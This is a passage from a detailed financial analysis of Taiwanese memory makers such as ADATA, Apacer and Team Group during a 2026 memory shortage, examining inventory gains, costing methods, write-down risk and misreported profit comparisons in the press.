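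The same two margins give a rough estimate of how much ADATA gained from its inventory. First-quarter revenue would have produced gross profit of about NT$3.6 billion at a margin of 13.7%, and about NT$6.4 billion at 24.34%. Actual gross profit was NT$14.5 billion, so between 55% and 75% of it was probably an inventory gain.

ADATA may have earned some of that extra profit by buying chips at contract prices and selling modules at prices closer to the higher spot price. It would have earned this difference even on chips it had just received, and could keep earning it as long as the shortage lasts, whereas gains on old stock require prices to keep rising.

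ADATA's margin has shrunk quickly before. In the second quarter of 2017, its gross margin fell from 18.2% to 11.3% and its net profit fell about 60%, according to Taipei Times. Memory prices were still rising then, but more slowly. In the third quarter of 2021, when prices fell, gross margin dropped from 18.2% to 10.5% and net profit from NT$1.55 billion to NT$35 million, Taipei Times reported. Currency losses and other non-operating items accounted for NT$294 million of the decline in profit. Both times the margin started at about 18%, so it had much less room to fall than in 2026.

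### How accounting affects the timing

International accounting rules let a company choose how it assigns costs to the goods it sells. With the first-in, first-out method, it uses the cost of its oldest stock. With the average-cost method, it averages the costs of old and new purchases, so expensive new chips raise the reported cost of every sale even while cheaper ones are still in stock.

For example, a company holds 200 chips that cost $100 each when the market price jumps to $190 and stays there. Every quarter it buys 100 chips at $190, then sells 100 for about $220 each, its usual 16% markup on the market price.

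| Quarter after the price rise | Cost per chip sold, first-in first-out | Gross margin | Cost per chip sold, average cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 | 55% | $130 | 41% |
| Second | $100 | 55% | $150 | 32% |
| Third | $190 | 14% | $163 | 26% |
| Fourth | $190 | 14% | $172 | 22% |

Both methods eventually produce the same inventory gain of $18,000. The first-in, first-out method records all of it in the first two quarters, and then the margin drops suddenly. The average-cost method starts with a smaller gain and spreads the total over a much longer period.

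Losses can appear sooner than gains under either method. A company records a gain only when it sells its memory. If the price it expects to get for its stock falls below cost, it has to write the stock down immediately and report a loss before selling it.

ADATA did not give its inventory costing method in the April release. If it uses average cost, the chips it bought in early 2026 were already reducing its first-quarter margin, and some of the benefit from its cheaper, older stock would come in later quarters.

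### NT$50 billion of memory

ADATA responded to the shortage by buying as much memory as it could. Its inventory had reached NT$30 billion by March, earlier than planned, according to Han in *Memory boom lifts Adata to record 4Q profit*. Taipei Times reported that inventory was NT$40 billion by late April and that the company aimed to reach NT$50 billion (about US$1.6 billion) in June. In early June, ADATA's founder and chairman, Simon Chen, told 高 that inventory would exceed NT$50 billion in the third quarter, so the company seems to have been somewhat behind schedule. Its sales were growing quickly, and it had to replace what it sold before its inventory could grow.

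At the first quarter's rate of sales, NT$40 billion of stock would cover about ten months of costs. It would run out sooner than that, because the same money bought fewer of the newer, more expensive chips.

The April release has an income statement but no balance sheet, so it doesn't show how ADATA paid for its inventory. ADATA's net profit for the two quarters to March was NT$14.3 billion, a little over a third of the value of its inventory in April, so those profits alone could not have covered it. The rest must have come from capital built up earlier, new shares, loans or unpaid bills. New shares may have supplied some of it, since ADATA had 317 million shares in early 2026, 8% more than in late 2024. The mix matters because a company that borrows to buy inventory still has to repay the loan if prices fall.

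ADATA also needed willing suppliers when chip makers were cutting deliveries to module makers. Chen said in June that ADATA had secured stable and sufficient supplies directly from chip makers through various kinds of partnership. He did not name the suppliers or describe the terms, which largely determine how much risk ADATA is taking. A contract that guarantees volume but lets the price follow the market would keep ADATA supplied but would not hold down the cost of new stock.

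If ADATA had paid current prices for all NT$50 billion of its stock, a 10% fall in market prices would cut the stock's sale value by nearly NT$6 billion, more than half the company's first-quarter net profit. Older, cheaper chips provide some protection, but it shrinks as ADATA sells and replaces them.

### Simon Chen's case for a lasting shortage

Chen has argued all year that the shortage will last. In April he pointed out that the large chip makers had stopped producing DDR4 and that HBM was scarce, and called the shortage "a new norm". In June he added that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems hold several times as much memory as earlier ones, and he predicted a worse shortage in 2027. *Adata sees memory uptrend extend into 1H27* (Han, 2026) reports that by August ADATA expected both DRAM and NAND prices to rise through the first half of 2027. In October, Chen cited robots, self-driving cars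 and satellites as further sources of demand, according to 三立新聞網's *25年來最猛獲利！威剛前三季賺336億 EPS首飆破百元大關*.

He has a strong interest in making this case, because rising prices increase the value of ADATA's stock and customers who expect a shortage are more likely to buy early. The huge inventory suggests that he believes his own forecast, but ADATA may still have bought too much.

ADATA's record as a forecaster is mixed. In November 2021, it expected the oversupply of DRAM to end in the second half of 2022, but it got much worse and was still severe at the start of 2023. ADATA did better in 2026, when it correctly predicted records for both the second and third quarters and estimated smaller second-quarter price increases than TrendForce did.

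TrendForce, which holds no memory stock, also expects DRAM prices to keep rising through 2027, but by only 5–10% in that year's first quarter and less after that. At a 16% markup, a 5–10% price rise gives a gross margin of 18–22%. ADATA's margin could therefore fall by more than half from its level in the first quarter of 2026, even if Chen is right that memory will remain scarce.

Chen's forecast is weaker for NAND, which TrendForce's July report suggested could be oversupplied in 2027. ADATA has become more dependent on NAND, with SSDs rising from 26% of its sales in March to 36.5% in May.

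### Costs catch up in the second and third quarters

ADATA's first-half revenue was NT$64.27 billion, which puts the second quarter at about NT$38.2 billion (Han, 2026, *ADATA revenue tops 2025 full-year total as memory supercycle gains pace*). Second-quarter net profit was NT$10.77 billion (DIGITIMES, 2026, *威剛2Q首度獲利突破百億元 記憶體買方2027恐無議價空間*). That figure appears to include profit belonging to outside investors in ADATA's subsidiaries, since earnings of NT$32.39 per share imply about NT$10.3 billion for ADATA's own shareholders. The table therefore uses total net profit for every quarter. The third-quarter figures are the totals for the year minus the earlier quarters.

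| Quarter | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Change from previous quarter | Net profit (NT$ billion) | Change from previous quarter | Net profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | 26.1 | +65% | 9.98 | +131% | 38% |
| Q2 2026 | 38.2 | +46% | 10.77 | +8% | 28% |
| Q3 2026 | 53.0 | +39% | 12.9 | +20% | 24% |

ADATA sold as much in the third quarter as in all of 2025, and each quarter set a new profit record. But it kept 55 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as net profit in the first quarter, only about 7 cents in the second, and about 14 cents in the third.

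Gross margin is a more direct measure of purchase costs, and it can be roughly estimated from net profit. The estimates below assume that ADATA paid tax at its first-quarter rate of 22% and had no other income. The lower figure in each range assumes that operating expenses stayed at their first-quarter level, and the higher figure assumes that they grew in line with revenue.

| Quarter | Rise in conventional DRAM contract price | Margin by the formula, 16% markup | ADATA's gross margin |
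|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 45–50% | 41–43% | 48.4% |
| Q1 2026 | 93–98% | 55–56% | 55.7% |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | 45–47% | about 42–45% (estimate) |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | 24–27% | about 36–40% (estimate) |

Rising purchase costs were clearly reducing ADATA's margin. On these estimates, its cost of goods rose from NT$11.6 billion in the first quarter to NT$21–22 billion in the second and NT$32–34 billion in the third. Some of the increase may reflect higher sales volumes, and sales to large customers at lower markups could also have reduced the margin. Yet over the same two quarters, gross margin rose from 67.9% to 85.7% at Nanya and from 40.8% to 70.5% at Macronix. Higher memory prices raised all three firms' revenue, but only ADATA also had to buy memory at those prices.

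The third-quarter margin was higher than the formula predicts. TrendForce's price estimate for that quarter may be too low, but even a 25% price rise would give a margin of only 31%. More likely, ADATA was still selling memory it had bought in the spring or earlier, before the large second-quarter price increase. If so, the inventory it built up early in the year was still adding to its profit in the summer. But this benefit was shrinking, because at the estimated third-quarter costs, NT$50 billion of stock would last four to five months, compared with ten months for the NT$40 billion it held in April.

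Other module makers' results support the same conclusion. Transcend, a Taiwanese competitor, reported third-quarter revenue of NT$16.07 billion, down 14.6% from the second quarter, while operating profit fell 40.5% to NT$8.41 billion, according to 三立新聞網's *記憶體缺貨潮未解！「這大廠」前3季EPS賺62.7元創高 第四季供需成焦點*. Its total costs therefore rose from about NT$4.7 billion to NT$7.7 billion, even though it sold less. *Transcend Information's 3Q26 profit falls 40%, 9M hits record* (Han, 2026) attributes the decline to lower shipments and higher purchase costs. Several of China's largest module makers also reported sharp falls in profit from the second quarter to the third, which *China's memory module bellwethers post record profits as 3Q26 momentum fades* (Hsiao, 2026) links to a shrinking windfall from low-cost inventory.

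GoldKey, a smaller module maker, avoided the decline and increased its third-quarter profit by 6.2% to a record NT$1.03 billion (Han, 2026, *GoldKey Technology posts record 3Q26 profit as industrial share rises*). How quickly each firm's profit falls depends on how much old stock it has left and who its customers are, so competitors' profits can peak at different times.

ADATA's revenue may already have peaked. It set a monthly record in August, when Taiwanese module makers were stocking up for 2027, according to *Adata, Team Group post record August revenue* (Han, 2026). Revenue fell to about NT$15.7 billion in September. It was NT$17.06 billion in October and will probably be lower in the fourth quarter than in the third, because customers are adjusting their inventories at the end of the year, according to *Adata revenue to dip slightly in 4Q26 as AI investment shifts overseas* (Han, 2026).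 TrendForce expects contract prices to rise 10–20% in the fourth quarter, so a fall in revenue would probably mean that ADATA is selling less memory.

If module prices fell as much as spot prices did in the three weeks to 3 December, a firm with a 16% markup would lose money on any chips it had bought just before the drop. ADATA still has older stock to sell, and contract prices may not follow spot prices down. But at the start of December it was planning to hold more memory than ever, at a much higher average cost than a year earlier.

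## Apacer and Team Group: two smaller module makers compared

Apacer had about a quarter of ADATA's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Team Group had about a third. Both are module makers, so they too made inventory gains when prices rose, but they sell to different customers and pay for their stock in different ways.

Apacer leans toward industrial customers, which build its memory into their own equipment. The investment arm of Advantech, a Taiwanese maker of industrial computers, is a shareholder and bought NT$290 million of new shares in 2024, according to Apacer's *Financial Statements With Independent Auditors' Report* (2026). Memory modules made up 53% of Apacer's sales in 2025, and "flash memory cards", a category that presumably includes its SSDs, made up another 46%.

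Team Group aims its products more at consumers, especially gamers and people who build their own PCs. Besides memory, SSDs, memory cards and USB drives, it sells PC cases, fans and coolers, according to Stock Analysis' *Team Group Inc. (TPE:4967)*. It also trades in electronic components. Apacer spent 2.0% of its 2025 revenue on research and development and Team Group 0.4%, which is consistent with Apacer adapting products for industrial buyers while Team Group sells standard ones in shops.

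Apacer has usually had the higher gross margin. From 2021 to 2024 it ranged from 16.6% to 23.3%, according to Stock Analysis' *Apacer Technology Income Statement*. Team Group's ranged from 5.9% to 11.2%, according to Stock Analysis' *Team Group Income Statement*.

### The first quarter of 2026

Apacer's figures in the table come from its *Announcement of material financial and business information* (2026), except for gross profit, which comes from Han's *Memory module maker Apacer beats full-year 2025 profit in first quarter*. Team Group's figures come from the results it released on 28 April (Team Group, 2026). Amounts are in billions of NT dollars, and changes are from a year earlier.

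| | Apacer | Team Group |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 7.04 (US$223 million) | 9.04 (about US$290 million) |
| Change in revenue | +244% | +69% |
| Cost of goods sold | 3.57 | 5.61 |
| **Gross profit** | 3.47 | 3.44 |
| Gross margin | 49% | 38% |
| **Profit before tax** | 2.33 | 2.86 |
| Profit before tax as a share of revenue | 33% | 32% |
| **Net profit for shareholders** | 1.86 | 2.29 |
| Change in net profit | +1,902% | +2,613% |

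Apacer attributed its increases mainly to higher market prices. Both companies' percentage increases in net profit are measured against small profits in the first quarter of 2025, about NT$93 million for Apacer and about NT$85 million for Team Group.

Team Group's revenue rose much less than memory prices did. Conventional DRAM contract prices had nearly tripled in the previous two quarters alone. Even if Team Group's own prices had only doubled over the year, it would have sold about 15% less memory than in early 2025. Apacer's revenue rose to 3.4 times its earlier level, so its volume probably held up better. Gamers can put off upgrades when memory becomes expensive, but manufacturers need it to finish machines that may sell for far more.

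Apacer's gross margin was 11 points higher than Team Group's, but its pre-tax margin was only slightly higher. Operating expenses and other items were 16% of revenue at Apacer and 6% at Team Group. Apacer's came to about NT$1.14 billion, more than its parent company's operating expenses for all of 2025. Some of this was probably pay linked to profit. Apacer set aside about 12% of its 2025 profit for staff and directors. At the same rate, the first quarter's share would have been about NT$0.3 billion, which leaves most of the increase unexplained.

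### Why the exchange asked for monthly profits

Companies listed in Taiwan publish their revenue every month but normally report profit only once a quarter. When trading in a company's shares becomes unusual, for example because the price moves very sharply within a few days, the Taiwan Stock Exchange instructs the company to publish its revenue and profit for the latest month and quarter. The figures are meant to let investors compare the share price with the state of the business. Macronix's March profit also became public this way.

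Team Group's shares had been volatile. They fell 18% in a week to NT$180 in early March, according to Simply Wall St, then closed 44% above that price, at NT$258.50, on 24 April. Four days later the company published its *Announcement due to the company's securities reaching the standard for public disclosure* (2026). Apacer had made its own filing on 22 April.

The rule may not always calm a market. The filings compare each figure only with the same period a year earlier, so in April investors who were already excited about memory shares saw profit increases of well over 1,000%. The companies also report the monthly figures without an auditor's review, but the figures show how profitability changed within the quarter.

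### Why Apacer had the higher gross margin

Apacer's higher usual markup explains only part of the gap. If both firms had started from their 2024 gross margins and sold old stock after a 90% price rise, their margins under the formula would have been about 56% for Apacer and 53% for Team Group, a gap of 3 points instead of 11. Their 2023 margins were much further apart, but starting from those would still produce a gap of only 8 points.

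The monthly figures suggest a better explanation. Subtracting March's results from the quarter's gives the combined results for January and February (amounts in billions of NT dollars).

| | Revenue | Profit before tax | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apacer, January–February | 3.97 | 1.31 | 33% |
| Apacer, March | 3.07 | 1.02 | 33% |
| Team Group, January–February | 4.13 | 1.70 | 41% |
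| Team Group, March | 4.92 | 1.16 | 24% |

Team Group was the more profitable of the two until March. Adding back its expenses gives a gross margin of roughly 48–51% in January and February, about the same as Apacer's for the whole quarter. The gap between the two companies opened in March, when Team Group's margin was only 27–30%.

Han, in *Team Group posts 50x profit surge in January*, reports that Team Group made a record monthly profit in January, more than 50 times the year-earlier figure, but that shipments fell in February because of the Lunar New Year holidays. Team Group's *2026-02 Monthly Revenue* (2026) shows that February revenue was NT$1.15 billion, down 22% from a year earlier. March revenue was more than four times February's.

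Large orders at a low markup could explain both the jump in sales and the drop in margin. A big customer can negotiate a better price than a shop can, and Team Group may also have sold some chips without making them into modules.

More expensive stock may also have reduced Team Group's margin. At the end of 2025, Team Group owed its suppliers an amount equal to 64% of its inventory, while Apacer owed 27%. This suggests that Team Group had bought more of its stock in the last months of the year, after prices had started to climb, though it could also mean that its suppliers gave it longer to pay. But rising purchase costs would normally reduce a margin over several months, so a few large orders explain the sudden fall better.

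### How the two firms paid for their stock

The next table shows the two parent companies at the end of 2025, in billions of NT dollars. Team Group's figures come from its *Parent Company Only Financial Statements and Independent Auditors' Report* (2026). Equity is what shareholders would have left if a company sold its assets at book value and paid everything it owed.

| | Apacer | Team Group |
|---|---|---|
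| Inventory | 4.61 | 9.13 |
| Inventory a year earlier | 1.23 | 5.16 |
| Total assets | 8.77 | 15.05 |
| Short-term bank loans | 1.62 | 3.05 |
| Owed to suppliers | 1.23 | 5.89 |
| Total liabilities | 3.73 | 10.20 |
| Equity | 5.03 | 4.85 |
| Liabilities as a share of assets | 43% | 68% |
| Inventory as a share of equity | 92% | 188% |

Apacer nearly quadrupled its inventory during 2025. It spent so much on memory that its operations used NT$2.16 billion of cash that year, despite a profit of NT$0.86 billion. It covered the shortfall mainly by borrowing another NT$1.33 billion from banks and withdrawing NT$0.93 billion from time deposits.

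Team Group relied more on credit and borrowing. The amount it owed suppliers nearly tripled and its short-term bank loans quadrupled, while its cash fell from NT$2.4 billion to NT$0.6 billion. In January 2026 it also raised about NT$2.7 billion by selling convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares, with a face value of NT$2 billion. The bonds pay no interest, but investors paid 34% more than face value, presumably because they expected the shares to be worth more.

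At the end of March, Team Group and its subsidiaries had NT$14.8 billion of liabilities and NT$21.9 billion of assets. Despite the record profit, liabilities were still 68% of assets because both had grown at about the same rate. Apacer was also still adding inventory, according to Han.

### What a 20% write-down would do

Like ADATA, both firms would have to write down their inventory if its expected selling price fell below cost. The table applies a 20% write-down to each firm's inventory at the end of 2025, with an assumed tax saving of 20% of the loss.

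| NT$ billion | Apacer | Team Group |
|---|---|---|
| Write-down | 0.92 | 1.83 |
| Loss after tax | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Equity before | 5.03 | 4.85 |
| Equity after | 4.29 | 3.39 |
| Fall in equity | 15% | 30% |
| Liabilities per NT$1 of equity, before | 0.74 | 2.10 |
| Liabilities per NT$1 of equity, after | 0.87 | 3.01 |

The same percentage loss does twice as much damage to Team Group, because it holds about twice as much inventory on slightly less equity. Neither firm would be insolvent, and either could have covered the loss with its net profit from the first quarter of 2026. But banks and suppliers might be less willing to give credit to a firm that owed three times its equity when it needed cash.

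A 20% write-down requires a much larger fall in prices. Ignoring selling costs, the fall is:

**price fall = 1 − 0.8 × (1 − gross margin)**

Selling prices would have to drop 59% to fall about 20% below the cost of stock that earns Apacer's first-quarter margin of 49%. The drop would have to be 50% at Team Group's margin of 38%, but only 31% for newly bought stock with a normal margin of 14%.

In the weak market of 2024, before the boom, Apacer wrote down its inventory by only NT$48 million, about 4% of the stock it held at the end of the year. But it had far less stock then, and prices had not recently tripled. PwC, which audits Team Group, treated the value of Team Group's inventory as one of the most important matters in the 2025 audit, citing the products' short lives and frequent price changes. KPMG's only such matter for Apacer was the value of businesses Apacer had acquired.

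Team Group's equity rose to NT$7.1 billion by the end of March. If its inventory had not changed since December, the same write-down would have reduced that equity by about 21%. If all the growth in its assets had been inventory, the reduction would have been about 36%. The true figure was probably in between, since customers would still have owed Team Group for many of its March sales.

### The second and third quarters

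Apacer's profit kept growing quickly in the second quarter. It earned NT$2.7 billion, 45.7% more than in the first quarter and more than in any previous full year, according to Han (2026) in *Apacer 2Q26 profit tops full-year record on memory shortage*. ADATA's net profit rose only 8% over the same period.

Team Group seems to have done less well. Google Finance's *Team Group Inc* gave earnings of NT$63.65 per share in early October, apparently for the four quarters to June. The first quarter of 2026 contributed NT$27.00 of that. Team Group earned NT$12.07 per share in the last three quarters of 2025, probably most of it in the final two, which the total also includes. That leaves about NT$25–27 for the second quarter of 2026, or a profit of roughly NT$2.1–2.6 billion, depending on the number of shares. This was probably close to the first quarter's NT$2.29 billion, which would make sense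 if March's lower margin had continued on higher sales.

Team Group's market value in October implies that it had about 99 million shares, up from 85 million at the end of 2025. Many bondholders had probably converted their bonds into shares. Conversion makes the company safer by removing debt, but it also divides the profit among more shares.

Team Group and ADATA both set monthly revenue records in August. Team Group's profit may not have risen with its revenue, since Transcend's profit fell sharply in the third quarter. GoldKey, which was selling more to industrial customers, still increased its profit that quarter. If the type of customer explains the difference, Apacer was in a better position than Team Group.

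Investors did not expect profits at either firm to last. On 24 September Apacer's shares traded at NT$200, 5.1 times its earnings per share over the past year, according to Google Finance's *Apacer Technology Inc*. Team Group's shares traded at 4.3 times earnings in early October. In early March, before the record results, they had traded at 59 times earnings, even though the share price was a third lower then.

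## The claim that one quarter beat all of 2025

ADATA said in its release of 28 April that its first-quarter net income was NT$9.9 billion, "exceeding the company's full-year 2025 earnings". Commercial Times made the same comparison for five Taiwanese firms, and English-language hardware sites retold the story. The claim is correct for all five firms' profits, but some of the sites changed it to a claim about revenue.

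### Profit became revenue

The mistake may have begun with the word "earn", which can mean either to take in revenue or to make a profit. Wccftech wrote of a "huge boost to revenue" and, in the same sentence, of firms earning more in one quarter than in all of the previous year. Tech4Gamers' *Memory Makers Earn More In Q1 2026 Than In The Entire Year* (2026) went further, reporting that five major chip manufacturers had generated more revenue in the quarter than in all of 2025. None of the five had, and three of them do not manufacture chips.

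| Revenue, NT$ billion | Q1 2026 | All of 2025 | Q1 2026 as a share of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanya | 49.1 | 66.6 | 74% |
| Apacer | 7.0 | 11.1 | 63% |
| ADATA | 26.1 | about 53 | 49% |
| Team Group | 9.0 | 20.4 | 44% |
| Macronix | 10.5 | 28.9 | 36% |

The revenue claim became true for Nanya in the second quarter of 2026, when it sold NT$82.5 billion of memory, more than in all of 2025. It became true for ADATA in the third quarter, but Macronix's revenue that quarter was still below its 2025 total.

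A firm can earn more profit in one quarter than in the whole previous year, even on less revenue, if it keeps a much larger share of each sale. Nanya kept 53% of its first-quarter revenue as net profit, compared with 10% in 2025. Its first-quarter revenue was 0.74 times its revenue for all of 2025, but its margin was 5.4 times as high, so its profit was about 3.9 times as large.

### ADATA's growth became everyone's

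Wccftech put ADATA's 17-fold profit increase in a subheading and added that other firms were seeing a "similar boost". But profit rose to about 20 times its year-earlier level at Apacer and about 27 times at Team Group. Nanya and Macronix had made losses a year earlier, so the change in their results can't be expressed as a multiple. Together, the five firms lost about NT$2.1 billion in the first quarter of 2025.

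Tech4Gamers applied the 17-fold increase to ADATA alone but compared it with "2025" instead of the first quarter of 2025. If that were right, ADATA would have earned only about NT$0.5 billion in all of 2025, but it earned more than ten times that. Club386's *ADATA’s profit jumps by over 2,800% compared to last year* (2026) reports the increase in operating profit, which grew more than net profit. That figure is correct, but a reader who saw both headlines could easily think one of them was wrong.

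Wccftech also made two mistakes about Macronix. It listed the company among those with record revenue, though its revenue had been higher in several quarters of 2021 and 2022. It wrote that Macronix had taken over the low-end DRAM market from Samsung, but Macronix makes flash memory, and the business Samsung left was an older kind of NAND.

A remark by Simon Chen of ADATA was also translated badly. Wccftech quoted a machine translation in which the supply of DDR4 and DDR5 is "converging". Taipei Times reported that the major producers were stopping production of both, which cannot be right for DDR5, because it is the main memory in new servers. Chen probably used the Chinese word 收斂, which can mean converging or shrinking, and meant that supply was shrinking.

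### The five firms' profits

The table gives net profit in billions of NT dollars. For ADATA it uses the profit that belongs to the company's own shareholders.

| Company | Q1 2025 | All of 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q1 2026 divided by all of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanya | −1.94 | 6.60 | 26.06 | 3.9 |
| ADATA | 0.53 | about 7–8 (estimate) | 9.53 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Team Group | 0.085 | 1.11 | 2.29 | 2.1 |
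| Apacer | 0.093 | 0.86 | 1.86 | 2.2 |
| Macronix | −0.87 | −3.31 | 1.78 | not meaningful |
| **All five** | about −2.1 | about 12–13 | 41.5 | a little over 3 |

Nanya's profit for 2025 comes from TrendForce's *Nanya Tech Posts Record Q4 EPS NT$3.58* (2026). Nanya Technology's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) support that figure by showing that its retained earnings grew by NT$6.62 billion during 2025. KPMG reviewed these accounts, a lighter check than an audit. The figures for Apacer and Team Group come from Han and Hsiao's *Memory makers Team Group and Apacer post record profits*, and Apacer's audited accounts show the same profit.

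The figure for Macronix's loss comes from Washinmura's *Macronix International Co., Ltd. (2337) Reports Q4 2025 Financial Results* (2025). Despite the title, the loss is for the whole year. The page gives revenue of NT$28.88 billion, but Macronix's fourth-quarter revenue was NT$7.7 billion. Washinmura's *Nanya Technology (2408) Reports Q4 2025 Earnings Per Share of NT$2.13* (2025) has the same error. The revenue it labels quarterly, NT$66.587 billion, matches the annual figure that Taiwan News reported.

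The estimate for ADATA starts from its 2025 profit before tax, which *Adata posts over NT$10 billion in profit before tax in 2025* (Han and Strom) takes from the company's unaudited monthly results. ADATA's shareholders kept 71% of pre-tax profit in the first quarter of 2025 and 73% in the fourth. At those rates, a pre-tax profit of NT$10–11 billion for the year would leave them about NT$7–8 billion.

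ADATA received most of the attention, but of the four firms that made money in 2025, it beat its full-year profit by the smallest margin. In December 2025 alone, it earned NT$2.55 billion before tax, almost as much as in the whole third quarter. At that rate, it would have needed about four months to match its 2025 profit, so a moderate further rise in prices was enough for it to beat that profit in three.

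Apacer and Team Group probably passed their 2025 profits by the end of February. Assuming a 20% tax rate, their after-tax profits for January and February were about NT$1.05 billion at Apacer and NT$1.36 billion at Team Group, more than each firm earned in all of 2025.

Macronix is on the list only because it lost NT$3.3 billion in 2025, so any first-quarter profit would have beaten that year's result. Its first-quarter profit was smaller than the 2025 loss.

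Nanya's ratio is also higher because the company lost about NT$6 billion in the first half of 2025, which reduced its full-year profit. The ratio is 3.9 against the full year but 2.1 against the two profitable quarters alone.

The fourth quarter of 2025 is a better basis for comparing the firms, since all of them except Macronix were profitable by then. First-quarter profit was 2.3 times its fourth-quarter level at ADATA, 2.4 times at Nanya, 2.8 times at Team Group and 4.5 times at Apacer. Apacer's increase may partly reflect timing. Han and Hsiao report that it sold cautiously in the fourth quarter, and its revenue fell 2.7% even though prices were rising. If it held memory back and sold it for much more in 2026, that would have lowered its 2025 profit and raised its first-quarter profit.

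### Growth from a loss

Nanya's reported profit growth of 1,443% comes from dividing the change in profit by the size of the earlier result, ignoring the minus sign:

**(26.06 + 1.94) ÷ 1.94 = 14.43, or 1,443%**

Without that adjustment, the formula would give −1,443%, as if profit had collapsed. The adjusted figure is positive but is still a poor measure of how well the company did. In the next table, Nanya's profit for the first quarter of 2026 stays the same and only the result a year earlier changes.

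| Result in Q1 2025 (NT$ billion) | Improvement to Q1 2026 (NT$ billion) | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 0.10 | 26.16 | 26,160% |
| Loss of 1.94 (actual) | 28.00 | 1,443% |
| Loss of 10.00 | 36.06 | 361% |
| Profit of 1.94 | 24.12 | 1,243% |

For the same current profit, a larger loss a year earlier produces a smaller growth figure, even though the company has improved by more. If two companies now make the same profit, but one earned NT$1.94 billion a year earlier and the other lost that amount, their growth rates would be only 200 percentage points apart. Macronix's profit grew about 305% by the same formula, roughly a fifth of Nanya's rate, but its recovery was not necessarily a fifth as strong.

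Such percentages can also hide an earlier loss. *Macronix January profit surges 195%; OSE, Walton earnings rise*, by Han and Li, reports a pre-tax profit of NT$304 million for January 2026. If the 195% were ordinary growth, Macronix would have earned about NT$103 million in January 2025, which is hard to reconcile with its large loss for that quarter. If the 195% was measured from a loss, Macronix lost about NT$320 million in January 2025, which fits much better.

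A growth rate measured from a small profit can mislead in a similar way, as ADATA's later results show. 吳 (2026) reports in *威剛前3季賺贏過去25年！EPS衝101.47元 陳立白示警DRAM缺貨加劇* that profit attributable to ADATA's shareholders was NT$12.61 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 616.4% from a year earlier. ADATA earned more than in the first quarter of 2026, but its growth rate was about a third as high. This was because profit in the third quarter of 2025 had been about NT$1.76 billion, more than three times the profit in the first quarter of that year.

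According to 吳's headline, ADATA's profit for the first nine months of 2026 exceeded that of the past 25 years.

### The largest suppliers

The claim also holds for Samsung, by a wide margin. Its chip division alone made an operating profit of 53.7 trillion won in the first quarter (Digital Today, 2026), while the whole company, including phones, televisions and home appliances, made 43.6 trillion won in all of 2025 (Financial News, 2026). The chip division must have earned less than that in 2025 unless Samsung's other businesses lost money over the year as a whole. In the fourth quarter, those businesses earned about 3.7 trillion won and the chip division earned 16.4 trillion (Digital Today, 2026).

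The division also makes processors and manufactures chips for other companies. Its contract manufacturing business was still struggling to turn a profit, so memory alone may have earned more than the division's total. Samsung (2026) attributes the record to its technological leadership in memory and to higher selling prices. But revenue at the chip division rose 86% in one quarter, and a company's technology does not improve that much in three months, so prices must have been the main cause. Analysts had expected the whole company to earn 38.1 trillion won, a third less than the 57.2 trillion it reported.

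SK hynix is the exception, because its first-quarter operating profit of 37.61 trillion won was about 80% of the roughly 47.2 trillion it earned in 2025. The quarter was extraordinarily profitable, but SK hynix had also done very well in 2025, largely because it led the HBM market. It kept almost half of its 2025 revenue as operating profit, so even with no costs, it would have needed nearly half of that year's revenue in one quarter to beat 2025's profit. It also gained less than Samsung from the increase in DRAM prices because HBM made up more of its shipments.

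Micron's quarterly net profit of $13.79 billion was 1.6 times its profit for fiscal 2025, but that year ended in August, before the steepest price increases. Over the four quarters to November 2025, a closer match to the calendar year, Micron earned roughly $12 billion. The quarterly profit still exceeds that total, but by only about 15%.

### Three more Taiwanese firms

Commercial Times's five were not the five most profitable memory companies in Taiwan. The list left out Winbond, Phison and Transcend, each of which earned more than Macronix, Apacer and Team Group combined. Winbond, at least, was probably left out because it published its results on 5 May, about a week after ADATA.

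| Net profit, NT$ billion | Q1 2026 | All of 2025 | Q1 2026 divided by all of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phison | 15.18 | 5.8 in the first and fourth quarters | probably above 1 |
| Winbond | 10.11 | 3.96 | 2.6 |
| Transcend | 8.12 | 5.57 | 1.5 |

Winbond makes DRAM, flash memory and logic chips, which process data instead of storing it. In its annual results, Winbond (2026) attributed 34% of 2025 revenue to logic chips and 29% to its customized memory line, which is mainly DRAM. The customized memory line brought in about NT$18 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than two thirds of the line's 2025 total of NT$26 billion. In the second quarter it brought in about NT$32 billion, more than in all of 2025. Winbond reports that the line's average selling price roughly doubled that quarter, partly because it sold a more valuable mix of products. The company's net profit for the second quarter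 was NT$24.3 billion, about six times its profit for all of 2025.

Phison designs the controller chips that manage data in SSDs and also sells complete drives, so it has to buy NAND. Its first-quarter net profit was 227.8% higher than in the previous quarter and 1,230.3% higher than a year earlier, according to StorageNewsletter's *Phison*. Those percentages imply profits of about NT$1.1 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and NT$4.6 billion in the fourth. For the claim to fail, Phison would have had to earn more than NT$9.4 billion in the second and third quarters combined, when memory prices were lower. That is very unlikely, since it is about twice the fourth-quarter profit. But NT$3.1 billion, or 17%, of Phison's profit before tax in the first quarter of 2026 came from investments, currency gains and other items rather than from selling products.

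Transcend had the highest gross margin of these Taiwanese firms, at 76.39%, according to Han's *Transcend 1Q26 profit jumps 20-fold as gross margin hits 76%*. The figure for its 2025 profit comes from Washinmura's *Transcend Information Inc. Reports Q4 2025 Earnings Per Share of NT$12.98* (2025), assuming the site again mislabeled a full year as one quarter.

At that margin, a module maker sells memory for 4.2 times its cost. If Transcend charged a usual markup of 16%, market prices must have risen to about 3.7 times their level when it bought its stock. Conventional DRAM contract prices had only about tripled since the third quarter of 2025, so Transcend was probably selling a good deal of memory bought in the first half of 2025 or earlier, unless it was also charging an unusually high markup. Its old stock helps explain its huge first-quarter profit and the sharp fall in profit by the third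 quarter.

### The five firms beside the big three

The Korea Times (2026) converts Samsung's total operating profit of 57.2 trillion won to $38.55 billion. The table uses the same exchange rate for SK hynix. For the Taiwanese firms, it uses the rate in the Taipei Times's report on ADATA. The table lists operating profit for every company except Apacer and Team Group, for which it lists profit before tax.

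| Company | Profit, Q1 2026 (US$ billion) |
|---|---|
| Samsung's chip division | 36.2 |
| SK hynix | 25.3 |
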